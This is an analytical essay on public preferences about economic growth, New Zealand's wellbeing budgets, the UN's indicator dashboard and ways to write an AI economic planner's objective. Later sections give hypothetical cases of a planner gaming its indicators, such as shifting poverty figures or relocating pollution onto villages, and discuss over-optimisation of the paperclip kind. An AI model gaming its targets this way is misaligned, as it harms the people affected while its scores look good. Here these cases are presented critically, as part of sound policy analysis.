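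Votes have real consequences, but a vote for a party covers many issues at once. Suppose 60 out of 100 voters would accept slower growth in return for cleaner rivers, but 15 of them vote for a pro-growth party because they like its health policy. If the other 40 voters also choose that party, it wins by 55 votes to 45, although most voters disagree with it about growth.

Surveys and votes can conflict. In a 2005 Gallup poll, 53 percent of Americans said protecting the environment should come before economic growth, and 36 percent put growth first. Gallup contrasted this result with the old saying that people "vote their pocketbooks".

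### Growth or the environment

Since 1984, Gallup has asked people to choose between protecting the environment, "even at the risk of curbing economic growth", and pursuing growth, "even if the environment suffers to some extent". In March 2026, 58 percent of Americans chose the environment and 34 percent chose growth.

Americans have prioritized the environment over economic growth in most years, but not from 2009 to 2013, when the economy was weak. Gallup's *Americans Firm in Prioritizing Economy Over Environment* (2010) reports that 53 percent favored growth and 38 percent the environment, and that opinion since 2001 had mostly followed people's view of the economy. The Hill's *Fewer Americans prioritizing environment over economic growth in recent years* (2021) reports a similar shift during the pandemic, with the share prioritizing the environment falling from 65 percent in 2019 to 50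 percent in 2021.

The 2026 result doesn't fit that pattern. The Pew Research Center's *Americans’ evaluations of the economy remain negative* (Oliphant, 2026) found that Americans had a low opinion of their economy. The environment still led by 24 points. One possible reason is that people were worried about the cost of healthcare, housing, food and energy, which is a different concern from too little growth.

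National averages also don't show how sharply views differ by party. Jones's *Poll: Record Party Gap on Environment-Economic Growth Tradeoff* reports that 78 percent of Democrats but only 20 percent of Republicans in a Gallup poll put the environment ahead of economic growth.

Drews and van den Bergh (2016), in *Public views on economic growth, the environment and prosperity*, pointed out that earlier polls typically made people choose between growth and the environment. That choice has no good answer for someone who thinks growth can be green. Their own survey asked 1,008 Spaniards about a wider range of beliefs. Some researchers have since let people choose among growth at all costs, green growth, agrowth and degrowth. Savin, King and colleagues (2026), in *Views of EU citizens on economic growth and implications for climate policy*, summarise the results for Spain in 2014 and for Britain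 and Australia in 2023. Green growth was the most popular, generally chosen by 50 to 60 percent. About 20 percent chose agrowth, and 10 to 15 percent chose degrowth. About 20 percent chose growth at all costs in Britain and Australia, but only 4 percent did in Spain.

Of the four options, growth at all costs is the closest to growth maximisation, and even in the countries where it was most popular, about four in five people chose something else. But these surveys were about environmental damage. Some people might accept losing a forest for growth but not working weekends, or the other way round.

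### Growth as a means

Savin and colleagues also ran their own survey in the summer of 2024 and analysed answers from 16,781 people in 13 European Union countries. People rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements: that growth is necessary to pay for environmental protection, that it is necessary to pay for public health and pensions, that it is essential for improving life satisfaction, and that the economy will be less stable without it. They did not have to choose between growth and something else.

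The researchers then grouped people with similar answers. They classed 25 percent as strongly pro-growth, 35 percent as moderately pro-growth, 32 percent as indifferent and 8 percent as sceptical.

This is good evidence that most Europeans want growth, but it doesn't show that they want it above all else. Three of the four statements are about what growth pays for or prevents. Someone who believes growth pays for pensions can agree strongly and still object to a planner that raises GDP by making people retire later. All four statements are also worded in favour of growth, and survey respondents tend somewhat to agree with whatever they read. The indifferent group may include people with a considered agrowth position as well as people who had never thought about the question.

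The results also depend on how researchers form these groups. *Opinion clusters in academic and public debates on growth-vs-environment* (Drews, Savin and van den Bergh, 2019) used 16 statements instead of four. The 2024 survey classed 69 percent of Spaniards as pro-growth, while an older study, cited in a list on the sustainability website Resilience, classed 61 percent of the Spanish public as supporters of agrowth or degrowth. The difference is large enough to suggest that much of it comes from the method, though Spaniards may also have changed their minds.

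People in poorer and more unequal countries tended to favour growth more, as its defenders would expect. Within countries, however, people with higher incomes favoured growth more than people with lower incomes did.

Even the poorest countries in the survey are rich by world standards, so the survey can't show what people in Niger or Bangladesh think. Eco-Business' *Climate experts from Global South cool on degrowth* reports on a survey of 789 climate policy researchers, in which those from poorer regions were less enthusiastic about degrowth. This is only indirect evidence about the public, whose views can differ widely from those of experts. Savin and colleagues found that 14 percent of climate policy researchers were pro-growth, compared with about 60 percent of EU citizens.

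### Degrowth with and without its name

Krpan, Basso and colleagues, in *Assessing public support for degrowth* (2025), surveyed 5,454 people in Britain and the United States in late 2023. One of their two studies randomly assigned people to rate a full degrowth proposal, a label, or both. The table shows the share who supported what they saw. Each figure is based on about 250 people, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

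| What people rated | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Full proposal without a label | 82% | 72% |
| Full proposal labelled "wellbeing economy" | 84% | 72% |
| Full proposal labelled "degrowth" | 74% | 68% |
| The word "degrowth" alone | 20% | 13% |

Krpan and colleagues found that the word "degrowth" did little to reduce support when it appeared alongside the proposal, and they conclude that people can get past their dislike of the word once they learn what degrowth involves.

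The proposal contained much more than lower production. In *How popular is ecosocialist transformation?*, Hickel lists some of its contents: cuts to damaging and unnecessary production, less purchasing power for the rich, universal public services, a public job guarantee, and democratic control over finance. Someone who cared only about public services could have supported the whole package. Hickel and Giorgos Kallis, two of the study's four authors, are also prominent advocates of degrowth, though critics can check the published wording.

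Average scores show how much people's answers depend on what they are reading. In Krpan and colleagues' other study, the proposal scored 5.4 out of 7 in Britain and 5.1 in the United States. The average answer to the four pro-growth statements in the EU survey works out at about 5.3 out of 7. These are different populations, but many people would probably respond favourably to both the proposal and the pro-growth statements.

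*Tired of climate targets?* is more pessimistic about public support for a shrinking economy. It treats the Covid-19 lockdowns as a natural experiment in degrowth and notes that they met resistance in many countries. It recommends agrowth instead, because telling people in advance that the economy will shrink is unlikely to win them over. The lockdown comparison is unfair to degrowth in one respect, since lockdowns also kept people from seeing their friends.

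### Choosing between bundles of goods

Stated-preference studies come closer to the choices a planner faces. Like Chupilkin's experiment on language models, they estimate how much weight each outcome gets, but they do so from people's choices between two hypothetical options. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) used this method with 4,608 Americans and 136 aspects of a good life or a good society.

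In some of the questions, people imagined voting on two national policies whose effects would last four years. One policy might bring "much higher" GDP growth and the other "somewhat higher" trust between people, with everything else equal. The researchers fitted the equation

preference = a + β₁·rating₁ + β₂·rating₂ + … + error

Preference runs from −1, for someone who much prefers the first policy, to +1, for someone who much prefers the second. Each rating runs from −1, if the first policy offers much more of that aspect, to +1, if the second does. The weight β is how strongly the aspect affects people's votes.

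| Aspect, in a vote on national policy | Weight |
|---|---|
| Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power | 0.39 |
| People having many options in life and the freedom to choose | 0.35 |
| The overall wellbeing of people and their families | 0.33 |
| People's health | 0.29 |
| People's financial security | 0.28 |
| Low unemployment | 0.24 |
| The condition of animals, nature and the environment | 0.22 |
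| Low inflation | 0.19 |
| GDP growth | 0.18 |
| Average income (GDP per person) | 0.17 |
| Equality of income | 0.16 |
| Total size of the economy (GDP) | 0.12 |
| People's material standard of living | 0.06 |

If one policy brought much higher growth and the other much less corruption, the equation would give a preference of 0.39 − 0.18 = 0.21 for reducing corruption. This is a mild preference, since the researchers' scale counts "slightly prefer" as 0.14 and "somewhat prefer" as 0.47.

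GDP growth ranked about 75th out of the 131 aspects in these votes. Its weight is clearly above zero, so people wanted growth, but they wanted many other things more. The smaller gaps in the table mean little, because most weights have a standard error of about 0.025.

These weights, like Chupilkin's, understate the appeal of growth because they leave out any support it would gain by creating jobs. Since both sets share this bias, they are worth comparing. The Americans gave growth three quarters of the weight they gave unemployment, while GPT-4o mini, in Chupilkin's original experiment, gave it less than a fifth. The comparison is rough because the Americans saw verbal descriptions and the model saw percentages, but a planner with that model's weights might pursue growth less than the public wants.

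A planner also can't use the study to work out how much growth to give up for a given fall in unemployment, because "much higher" has no fixed size. Averages hide disagreement here as well. The condition of animals, nature and the environment ranked first among liberals and 113th among conservatives.

When people chose between options for their own lives, they put a weight of 0.34 on financial security, and only five of the 113 aspects had a higher weight. They put 0.11 on their material standard of living and 0.03 on having a higher income than the people around them.

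Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, made the sizes more exact. People first rated each aspect of their lives from 0 to 100, then chose between changes such as 4 more points of one aspect and 5 more of another. The researchers assumed that a person picks aspect A over aspect B when

M(A) × change in A > M(B) × change in B

where M is the value of one extra point. From about 574,000 choices by 896 American online workers, they estimated that a point of financial security was worth about 2.7 times as much as a point of an average aspect. Three more points of security would therefore beat 8 more points of something average, by 8.1 to 8. Aspects to do with family wellbeing were worth even more, and status and prestige came last.

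People might play down their wish for status because it looks bad. Correcting for this raised the value of a high relative income but barely changed the overall ranking. The participants also tended to have lower incomes than other Americans, which may have raised the value they put on money.

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that people want family, money and health above all, which suggests that people do care about material things. But what they valued most about money was security against hardship. Growth can provide that security through better jobs and higher tax revenue. However, a planner could also raise GDP by cutting unemployment benefits so that people take jobs sooner, which would leave many of them less secure.

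### What voters do

Defenders of growth as a goal find their best evidence in elections. Voters often turn against governments during recessions, as Americans did against Herbert Hoover in 1932. Parties that promise growth also win. In 2024, Britain's Labour Party made growth its first "mission", promising the fastest sustained growth in the G7 group of rich countries, and won a large majority of seats with about a third of the vote.

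Swiss referendums are even more useful, because people vote on one proposal at a time. In 2012 two thirds of voters rejected a plan to raise the legal minimum paid holiday from four weeks to six. In February 2025 about 70 percent rejected a proposal to bring the economy within the planet's environmental limits in ten years. Opponents warned of the economic cost both times. These results cast serious doubt on whether the support in Krpan and colleagues' surveys would carry over to a real vote.

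These still aren't votes for maximising growth. The Swiss kept their four weeks of guaranteed holiday, which a planner scored only on GDP might have tried to abolish. Voters who punish a recession may be reacting more to lost jobs than to lost output. In 2024 US GDP grew by almost 3 percent, but the party in power lost the presidency after several years of high inflation.

Recent American polls fit this reading. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war among voters' top priorities before the 2026 midterm elections. *The "priorities gap" and the midterms* (Morris, 2026) more specifically lists inflation, jobs, and elections and democracy as the top issues. A planner could raise GDP without lowering grocery prices.

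Elections reveal little about what voters think of growth when every major party favours it. *Challenges in Assessing Public Opinion on Economic Growth Versus Environment* (Drews, Antal and van den Bergh, 2018) describes political support for growth as virtually unanimous, and suggests this is partly due to an assumed public consensus. New Zealand came closer to offering a choice, as one government introduced wellbeing budgets and a later one repealed the wellbeing law.

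### Citizens' assemblies

There is little evidence from informed deliberation. The most relevant case is probably France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate, which brought together 150 randomly selected people in 2019 and 2020. The government asked them for socially fair ways to cut emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. After months of hearing from experts, they approved 149 proposals, including limits on advertising and domestic flights. They rejected cutting the working week from 35 hours to 28, with about 65 percent voting against it.

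Degrowth relies on shorter working hours, so this result counts against the idea that people will choose degrowth once they know enough about it. The members voted in June 2020, during the pandemic recession, which may have affected the result. They were also willing to restrict particular kinds of consumption. But their task was to cut emissions, and they never had to decide whether growth should be France's goal.

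In *Deliberating a Sustainable Welfare–Work Nexus*, Lee, Koch and Alkan-Olsson (2023) developed ideas for work and welfare policy with a small group of citizens, then surveyed wider opinion to see how much democratic support the ideas had. This is a sensible way to combine deliberation with a survey, but the project started from a post-growth setting, so it didn't test whether people would choose one.

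### The question nobody has asked

No well-known survey, referendum or citizens' assembly has asked people whether they want an AI planner to maximise GDP. Most polls that ask people to choose between growth and something else mention only the environment and leave out free time, where the simulated planners did the clearest damage.

In the tax experiment by Mi and colleagues, the guided planner's policies would lengthen a 40-hour week to about 45 hours and raise GDP by about 9 percent. A pollster could ask people whether they would accept those hours for the extra income, and a citizens' assembly could hear from economists before answering the same question. A part-time cleaner who can't get enough shifts might well say yes, while a nurse who already works 50 hours might say no. A planner with a single national GDP target would treat their answers as the same.

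## Wellbeing budgets and indicator dashboards

A government that didn't want an AI planner to pursue GDP alone could give it a longer list of things to improve. New Zealand's government did roughly this with its own ministries in 2019 through what it called a wellbeing budget, in which ministers use measures of wellbeing to choose their spending priorities and report on them. Parliament wrote the idea into law in 2020. A new government later kept the word "wellbeing" but changed what it referred to, and Parliament repealed the law in 2026.

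### The Living Standards Framework

New Zealand's Treasury began work on its Living Standards Framework in 2011, long before any minister had promised a wellbeing budget. The version behind the 2019 budget covered twelve areas of present wellbeing, including health, housing, income, safety, social connections and how people use their time. It also covered four kinds of capital that people will need later: natural, human, social, and financial and physical. Felling a native forest might raise this year's incomes, but the loss would show up under natural capital.

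The Treasury published indicators for each area on a dashboard, which shows them side by side without adding them up. The cabinet couldn't work out from the dashboard whether to spend its next dollar on housing or on rivers, so it chose five priorities itself for 2019: mental health, child poverty, the incomes and skills of Māori and Pacific people, digital innovation, and the move to a low-emissions economy. The best-known result was a mental health package of 1.9 billion New Zealand dollars.

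### How a spending bid was assessed

A ministry that wanted new money had to justify its bid in the framework's terms. Health officials who wanted to put counsellors in schools, for example, would state which priority the plan served, which of the twelve areas it would affect, for whom, by how much and how soon, and how good the evidence was. They would also say whether the plan built up or ran down any of the four capitals. Treasury analysts reviewed the bid, and groups of ministers compared bids that served the same priority before the cabinet decided. The groups were supposed to stop ministers from fighting only for their own departments.

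For larger bids, officials could also use CBAx, a cost-benefit spreadsheet that the Treasury introduced in 2015. It comes with a database of standard money values for effects such as better health or less crime, so that two ministries claiming the same effect can count it in the same way. CBAx then works out the net present value of the bid:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate. At 5 percent, the Treasury's standard rate for much of the wellbeing-budget period, a dollar of benefit in thirty years counts for 23 cents. In October 2024 the Treasury adopted a 2 percent rate for social projects, which raises that figure to 55 cents. In this calculation, at least, a programme for small children with benefits far in the future looked better after the wellbeing budgets ended than during them.

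Loneliness and fear of crime have no market price. Economists can still put a money value on them by using surveys of life satisfaction, and some of the wellbeing values in CBAx rest on New Zealand survey data of this kind. The method finds the rise in income that would go with the same improvement in satisfaction. In a simple version,

value = income × (2^(s/d) − 1)

where s is how much a service raises a person's life satisfaction and d is how much a doubling of income raises it.

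Suppose d is 0.3 points, as Oparina and colleagues found. Suppose also that the school counsellors cost 10 million dollars and raise satisfaction by 0.1 points for one year in 1,000 families, each with an income of 50,000 dollars. If we treat each family as one person, the benefit is worth about 13,000 dollars per family, or 13 million in all, and the bid passes. But if doubling income raises satisfaction by 0.6 points, the benefit is worth only 6.1 million dollars and the bid fails. A minister who saw only the benefit-cost ratio would not know that the result depended on a disputed estimate of how income affects satisfaction.

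A planner could use a tool like CBAx far more easily than a dashboard, because CBAx produces a single number. That number depends on values assigned to each effect in advance, and officials can argue about those values only if they know where to find them.

### Did spending change?

In the most direct assessment, published in a New Zealand public sector journal in 2024, Derek Gill concluded that wellbeing budgeting had made no appreciable practical difference to major budget decisions, except in some very small programmes. The Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), which made the case for changing the law, relied on that assessment.

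Gill's conclusion is one expert's reading of the record, not a statistical test, and it would be hard to do much better because nobody knows what the same government would have spent without the framework. The mental health package looks like the strongest counterexample, but a government inquiry had already called for a large expansion of mental health services in 2018, and ministers might well have funded one without the framework.

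The process also affected only a small part of the budget. In 2019 the government had about 3.8 billion dollars a year for new operating spending, compared with total core spending of around 90 billion. Even if wellbeing analysis had determined where every new dollar went, about 96 percent of spending would have continued much as before.

Tukaki (2026), in *Beyond the Bottom Line*, an article for the Māori broadcaster Waatea News, is much more positive, writing that these budgets put the wellbeing of all New Zealanders at the heart of investment decisions. Both descriptions could be partly right, since ministers may have sincerely organised their new spending around wellbeing while most of the money still went to pensions, hospitals and schools.

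### What the 2020 law required

In 2020 Parliament amended the Public Finance Act, which governs how ministers tax, spend and borrow. Before each budget, the finance minister now had to state the wellbeing objectives that would guide it and explain how they would support long-term wellbeing. On budget day, the minister had to explain how the objectives had guided the government's decisions. The Treasury also had to publish a report on the state of wellbeing every four years.

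The law set no targets and didn't require the government to spend anything. The objectives had to relate to social, economic, environmental or cultural wellbeing, or to "any other matters" that the government thought would support long-term wellbeing, so almost any policy goal could qualify.

The coalition led by the centre-right National Party, which took office in late 2023, used that freedom in its first budget. According to the Treasury, the government said in its 2024 budget documents that its overall goals were also its wellbeing objectives, because meeting them was the most important thing it could do for New Zealanders' long-term wellbeing.

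### The case for repeal

The Treasury argued that the law had made budget documents more complicated. Readers found it hard to tell the wellbeing objectives apart from the overall goals and priorities for the year that ministers already had to state. It was also unclear whether the requirement had made governments more accountable. With deficits larger and longer than expected, the government wanted the law to focus on fiscal discipline. A future government could still set wellbeing objectives.

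The complaint about confusion is awkward because the Treasury's example of two sets of priorities that were hard to tell apart was the 2024 budget, in which the finance minister had declared them identical.

Officials also considered tightening the law by removing the "any other matters" clause, defining wellbeing, or requiring objectives to state outcomes that voters could hold a government to account for. They compared this option with repeal on four criteria, using plus and minus marks to rate each against the existing law.

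| Criterion | Repeal the requirements | Tighten them |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (counts double) | + | + |
| Consistency over time | − | + |
| Flexibility for governments | + | − |
| Likely to last | + | − |

If each mark is worth one point and transparency counts double, repeal wins by 3 points to 1. But the last two criteria overlap heavily. The Treasury expected a tighter law not to last because it would restrict future governments, which the flexibility criterion already measured. If the two are counted as one criterion, each option gets 2 points. The Treasury may still have been right to prefer repeal, but its scores don't show this very clearly.

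The Treasury was fairly open about how weak the evidence was. It expected repeal to leave the public with less detail in some cases, and to make budgets harder to compare over time. It was highly certain of only one benefit, a small saving in compliance costs. In a 2018 public consultation, most respondents had supported putting wellbeing objectives into law, though many had warned that the change would last only if both main parties supported it. Officials consulted only other public bodies about the repeal. The Treasury's own review panel found that this fell short of its standard for consultation, because budget reporting is meant to make governments accountable to the public.

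### How the requirement ended

The New Zealand Government titled its 2025 budget "The Growth Budget". Its *Budget Policy Statement 2026* again listed three overall goals: a more productive economy that lifts real incomes, better public services, and government accounts "back in order". The Government said these were "also the Government's wellbeing objectives", using almost the same words as two years earlier.

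The law still required ministers to explain how these objectives had guided the budget. They did so in one short annex to the New Zealand Government's *Fiscal Strategy Report 2026*. As evidence, they said that justice, health and education would get more money overall and that the government had found savings elsewhere, but most rich countries could say the same of most of their budgets.

New Zealand's *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026*, which received assent on 2 April and came into force on 1 July, repealed the duty to explain how wellbeing objectives had guided a budget. It also abolished the Treasury's wellbeing report and deleted the words "and wellbeing" from a heading.

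The general election of November 2026 left the future of the policy open. Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Christopher Luxon needs the support of the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power. Neville's *Wtf is going on and other burning post-election questions, answered* (2026) reports that the parties were still negotiating on 4 December. The old government was acting as a caretaker, which puts off significant decisions where it can. Nicola Willis, the finance minister who had ordered the changes to the law, was among the ministers who lost their jobs.

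Even so, the wellbeing requirement looks unlikely to return soon. Labour, which introduced it, can't reach a majority with the Greens and Te Pāti Māori, even if Opportunity joins them.

### Wales binds more people

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 has lasted longer than New Zealand's law, which mostly required one minister to publish some explanations. The Welsh Act binds dozens of public bodies, including the Welsh Government, local councils and health boards. Each must set wellbeing objectives and take all reasonable steps to meet them.

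Two outside officials also check public bodies' work, but neither can overrule a decision. The Future Generations Commissioner can review a body's conduct and recommend changes, and the body has to publish its response. The Auditor General for Wales examines whether public bodies set and pursue their objectives as the Act requires.

Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act contains seven national goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales, so a Welsh minister couldn't replace them just by declaring the government's programme equivalent. But public bodies write their own objectives, which leaves them some room to relabel their existing programmes as wellbeing objectives.

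The Act's effect is hard to judge. In 2019 Wales's First Minister cancelled a motorway near Newport that a planning inspector had recommended and the Commissioner had opposed. The Act probably helped the road's opponents, but the road would also have been very expensive.

### The United Nations' 31 indicators

In *Counting What Counts* (May 2026), an expert group appointed by the United Nations Secretary-General proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators for every country. The indicators fall into four parts and are meant to complement GDP.

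| Part of the dashboard | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Peace, human rights and the planet | 5 | Deaths in conflict; greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current wellbeing | 14 | Household disposable income; healthy life expectancy; loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1 percent; poverty |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people; environmental assets |

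The group favoured indicators that were relevant to policy, easy to understand, based on agreed international methods and already measured regularly in most of the world. Close to half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets UN members set for 2030. The group also chose only indicators that measure outcomes. For example, it included how long people live in good health but not how much a country spends on research, because research is a means to other things.

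The preference for existing data kept the list practical, but gaps remain. Figures for several indicators are two to four years late on average, whereas GDP is published every quarter. Nearly 80 percent of countries have data on violence against women by their partners, but only for 2018. The group also accepts that no indicator can adequately represent abuses such as torture or forced disappearances.

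Before the group had finished, people it consulted warned that too complicated a list could leave GDP as the default, since a journalist or a minister can remember one number but not thirty-one. The group agreed that a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators rise and others fall. It recommended developing a few headline figures and discussed two candidates. One adjusts household income for inequality, and the other also lowers it for poor results in areas such as health. The group's members couldn't agree to adopt either.

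Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed published reactions to the report and found that the most common recommendation was to develop one or more headline indicators. At an event covered by the International Institute for Sustainable Development, Otto Saki of the Ford Foundation cautioned against treating the new measures only as a technical exercise, because they should reflect what societies value and what people today owe to future generations.

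Governments are now discussing what to do with the proposal. A running account by the United Nations (2026) reports that it was broadly welcomed in May, though there were concerns about missing data, weak statistical offices and who would pay. A September discussion paper, based on more than 160 submissions, found support for a limited set of comparable indicators that countries could adapt. Participants were split over whether to have no headline figures, a few or a single index. Talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Meanwhile, Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data.

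The expert group wants governments to build the dashboard into their budgets, arguing that new measures last when they become part of ordinary government business. It lists New Zealand's wellbeing budgets among the examples, although the country's repeal had become law five weeks before the report came out.

### Giving a dashboard to a planner

Suppose a ministry gives an AI planner the 31 indicators and asks it to choose the better of two budgets. If one budget is better on every indicator, the choice is easy. But if each indicator were equally likely to favour either budget, independently of the rest, the chance of such a clean win would be

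2 × (1/2)³¹ ≈ 1 in a billion

If each indicator were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, a policy that improved one of only five indicators would still have just a 1 in 16 chance of worsening none of the others. Real indicators tend to move together, and many policies leave most of them unchanged, so improving one without worsening another is much more common than this. But a whole national budget will nearly always make at least one indicator worse.

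The planner then needs a value for cleaner air relative to a given rise in poverty, which a dashboard doesn't provide. If the ministry doesn't supply one, a language model will have to use its own priorities, which vary a lot between models. In Chupilkin's original experiment, GPT-4o weighted environmental harm more than three times as heavily as Claude Haiku 3.5 did. Two ministries with the same dashboard could get opposite advice because they had bought different models.

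Delays in data could also bias the choice. A planner that learns from results would detect a tax cut's effect on household income long before any effect on trust or natural assets, and might learn to favour the outcomes that appear first. George Gray Molina of the United Nations Development Programme made a related point about human policymakers at a UN event in July. He said that safety and happiness can change from day to day while climate and natural capital change over decades, and that nobody has yet worked out how to make policy for both at once.

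A long list can also leave out something important. None of the 31 indicators measures free time or working hours, although New Zealand's framework had an area for how people use their time. If a planner lengthened the working week, as one did in the simulations by Mi and colleagues, the UN dashboard would probably show higher household income and fewer people who can't get enough work. Exhaustion might show up in life satisfaction, loneliness or health, but only weakly and after a delay.

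The dashboard includes the share of time people spend on unpaid housework and care. If a planner treats a lower share as progress, it has the same incentive as a planner that targets GDP to move toddlers into nurseries. The UN's experts included the indicator to make unpaid work visible, so they would presumably object to this use. But a planner can't tell from the number alone whether a higher or lower share is better.

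### Relabelled goals and gamed indicators

New Zealand's experience suggests that writing "wellbeing" into a planner's instructions offers little protection. A planner told in 2019 to pursue the government's wellbeing objectives would have worked on mental health and child poverty. In 2026 the same planner with the same instruction would have worked on productivity, public services and lowering deficits. EconGym's pension authority has a similar mismatch between its label and its formula.

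A newly elected government is entitled to change a planner's goals, and many voters in 2023 wanted different priorities. But if the goals change and the name doesn't, people who supported the old goals may not notice. Numerical goals are harder to change unnoticed. New Zealand's Child Poverty Reduction Act 2018, for example, requires governments to set targets on specified measures of child poverty. A government can still weaken those targets, but it has to do so in public.

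Fixed numerical targets for wellbeing can be gamed, just as GDP targets can. Take the share of people below a poverty line, one of the UN's indicators, and suppose the line is 10 dollars a day. Ten people live on 9 dollars a day and ten live on 3. A planner with 10 dollars a day to give away can halve measured poverty by giving one dollar to each person in the better-off group. Giving the money to the poorest ten instead would raise them from 3 dollars to 4 and leave measured poverty unchanged.

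Other indicators on the list have similar weaknesses. One measures fine-particle pollution in cities, so a planner could improve it by moving a coal plant away from a city and upwind of some villages. Another measures the share of rural people who live within two kilometres of an all-season road, but not whether buses use the road. A third measures people's satisfaction with the last public service they used, which an office could raise by turning away its most difficult cases before they became users.

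One advantage of a dashboard over GDP here is that a trick aimed at one indicator can show up in another. Moving the coal plant leaves greenhouse gas emissions as high as before, and if the villagers fall ill, healthy life expectancy drops. But this only helps if somebody checks the other indicators and treats any harm they show as a reason to stop. A planner that only totals gains and losses would move the plant whenever cleaner city air outweighed the villagers' illness in its score.

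## Ways to write a planner's objective without maximising growth

The UN's dashboard lists things that matter, but a planner also needs a rule for choosing between two budgets when each does better on different goals. A ministry could weight the goals and add them up, maximise growth within limits, or set a minimum standard for every goal. It could also have the planner treat its stated objective as imperfect evidence of what people want. Planners with identical forecasts can recommend opposite policies if they follow different rules.

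### One choice, several rules

Suppose a planner has accurate forecasts for three policies. The figures are invented.

| Policy | Growth | Leisure | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4% | −5% | +6% |
| B | +2% | 0 | −1% |
| C | +0.5% | +4% | −5% |

Call the three changes g, ℓ and e. A weighted sum scores each policy as

score = g + a·ℓ − b·e

where a and b are the weights on leisure and emissions. A planner that maximises growth under a limit solves

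maximise g, subject to e ≤ 0

If there are thresholds on every goal, the planner has no score to maximise. It accepts any policy that meets all of them, for example

g ≥ 1, ℓ ≥ 0 and e ≤ 0

This is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth alone | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | A |
| Growth, with no rise in emissions | Not allowed | 2 | 0.5 | B |
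| Weighted sum, both weights 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | C |
| Weighted sum, both weights 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 | A |
| Thresholds: growth at least 1%, no loss of leisure, no rise in emissions | Fails | Passes | Fails | B |
| The same, but growth at least 0% | Fails | Passes | Passes | B or C |

The weighted sum is very sensitive to its weights. If leisure and emissions have the same weight, the planner chooses B only when that weight is between about 0.17 and 0.19. It chooses A below that range and C above it. Two officials who disagree slightly about the value of free time could therefore get the two most extreme policies.

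A fixed weight also takes no account of how much leisure people have. At a weight of 0.5, half a percentage point of growth makes up for a 1 percent loss of leisure, whether people have six free hours a day or two. The woman with 16 waking hours would not accept that, because each free hour is worth more to her the fewer she has.

A limit on emissions avoids this kind of trade because it rules out any rise in emissions, however much growth would result. But it protects only emissions. Suppose a policy D had growth of 2.1 percent, 8 percent less leisure and unchanged emissions. The planner would prefer D to B and give up a great deal of leisure for a tenth of a point of growth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that incomplete objectives in general carry this danger. The planner also gets no credit for C's 5 percent cut in emissions, because B already meets the limit.

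Some AI researchers also call this rule "satisficing". *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to steer a language model's answers, without retraining the model, by maximising one quality while keeping others above a threshold. The paper leaves open whether the method prevents over-optimisation. For an economic planner, whether growth is the goal being maximised matters more than what the rule is called.

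### The Doughnut

O'Neill and colleagues want AI systems to satisfice in the stricter sense. They start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns all available matter into them, including people. They propose that an AI instead meet several thresholds at once without pushing any one goal to an extreme. The thresholds are "non-substitutable", so cleaner rivers can't make up for hunger.

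The thresholds come from the Doughnut, a framework by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring is a social floor, below which people lack things such as health care, education or energy. Its outer ring is an ecological ceiling made up of planetary boundaries, which are limits on pressures such as climate change and water use. In this framework, a good economy stays between the rings. According to O'Neill and colleagues, humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries while billions of people still can't meet their essential needs.

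One illustration of the Doughnut framework is a hypothetical future in which AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. It also eases pressure on land but increases water use and worsens climate change. A planner maximising a weighted sum could approve that future if the gains in health were large enough. The Doughnut would show each loss separately, and a planner that treated its thresholds as binding would have to address every threshold the economy failed to meet.

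O'Neill and colleagues argue that an AI told to get humanity into the Doughnut is less likely to cause disaster than one told to maximise GDP. This is plausible, because an extreme policy will probably break at least one of the Doughnut's many limits. But they offer no experiment to support the claim, and the AI could still breach a limit that nobody thought to include.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI could pursue thresholds without combining them into a score. The user describes a set of acceptable outcomes, such as buying ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. The AI uses a model of its surroundings to work out which average outcomes are possible, and checks that some of them are acceptable. Before each action, it narrows its target to one it can still reach whatever happens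 next. There are usually several ways to succeed, so the AI can choose cautious actions.

The method guarantees success only if the AI's model is correct, and only on average. Suppose the ministry requires at least 1 percent growth, at least 1 percent more leisure and no rise in emissions. None of the three policies passes. But a lottery with a 30 percent chance of A and a 70 percent chance of C passes, with average growth of 1.55 percent, 1.3 percent more leisure and a 1.7 percent fall in emissions. If the planner repeated the decision every week, the results would come close to those averages, but with a once-in-a-generation pension reform, the country would run a 30 percent risk of getting A, which fails two of the three tests. The ministry could rule this out by applying the thresholds to each policy separately.

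### When nothing passes

A planner given the Doughnut as its objective today would probably find no available policy that meets it, since none of the countries that Kallis and colleagues plotted met it. The planner would then need a rule for choosing among policies that fall short.

Some learning systems handle this situation badly. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple rule that gives each action the value

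value = share of past trials × (average result − S)

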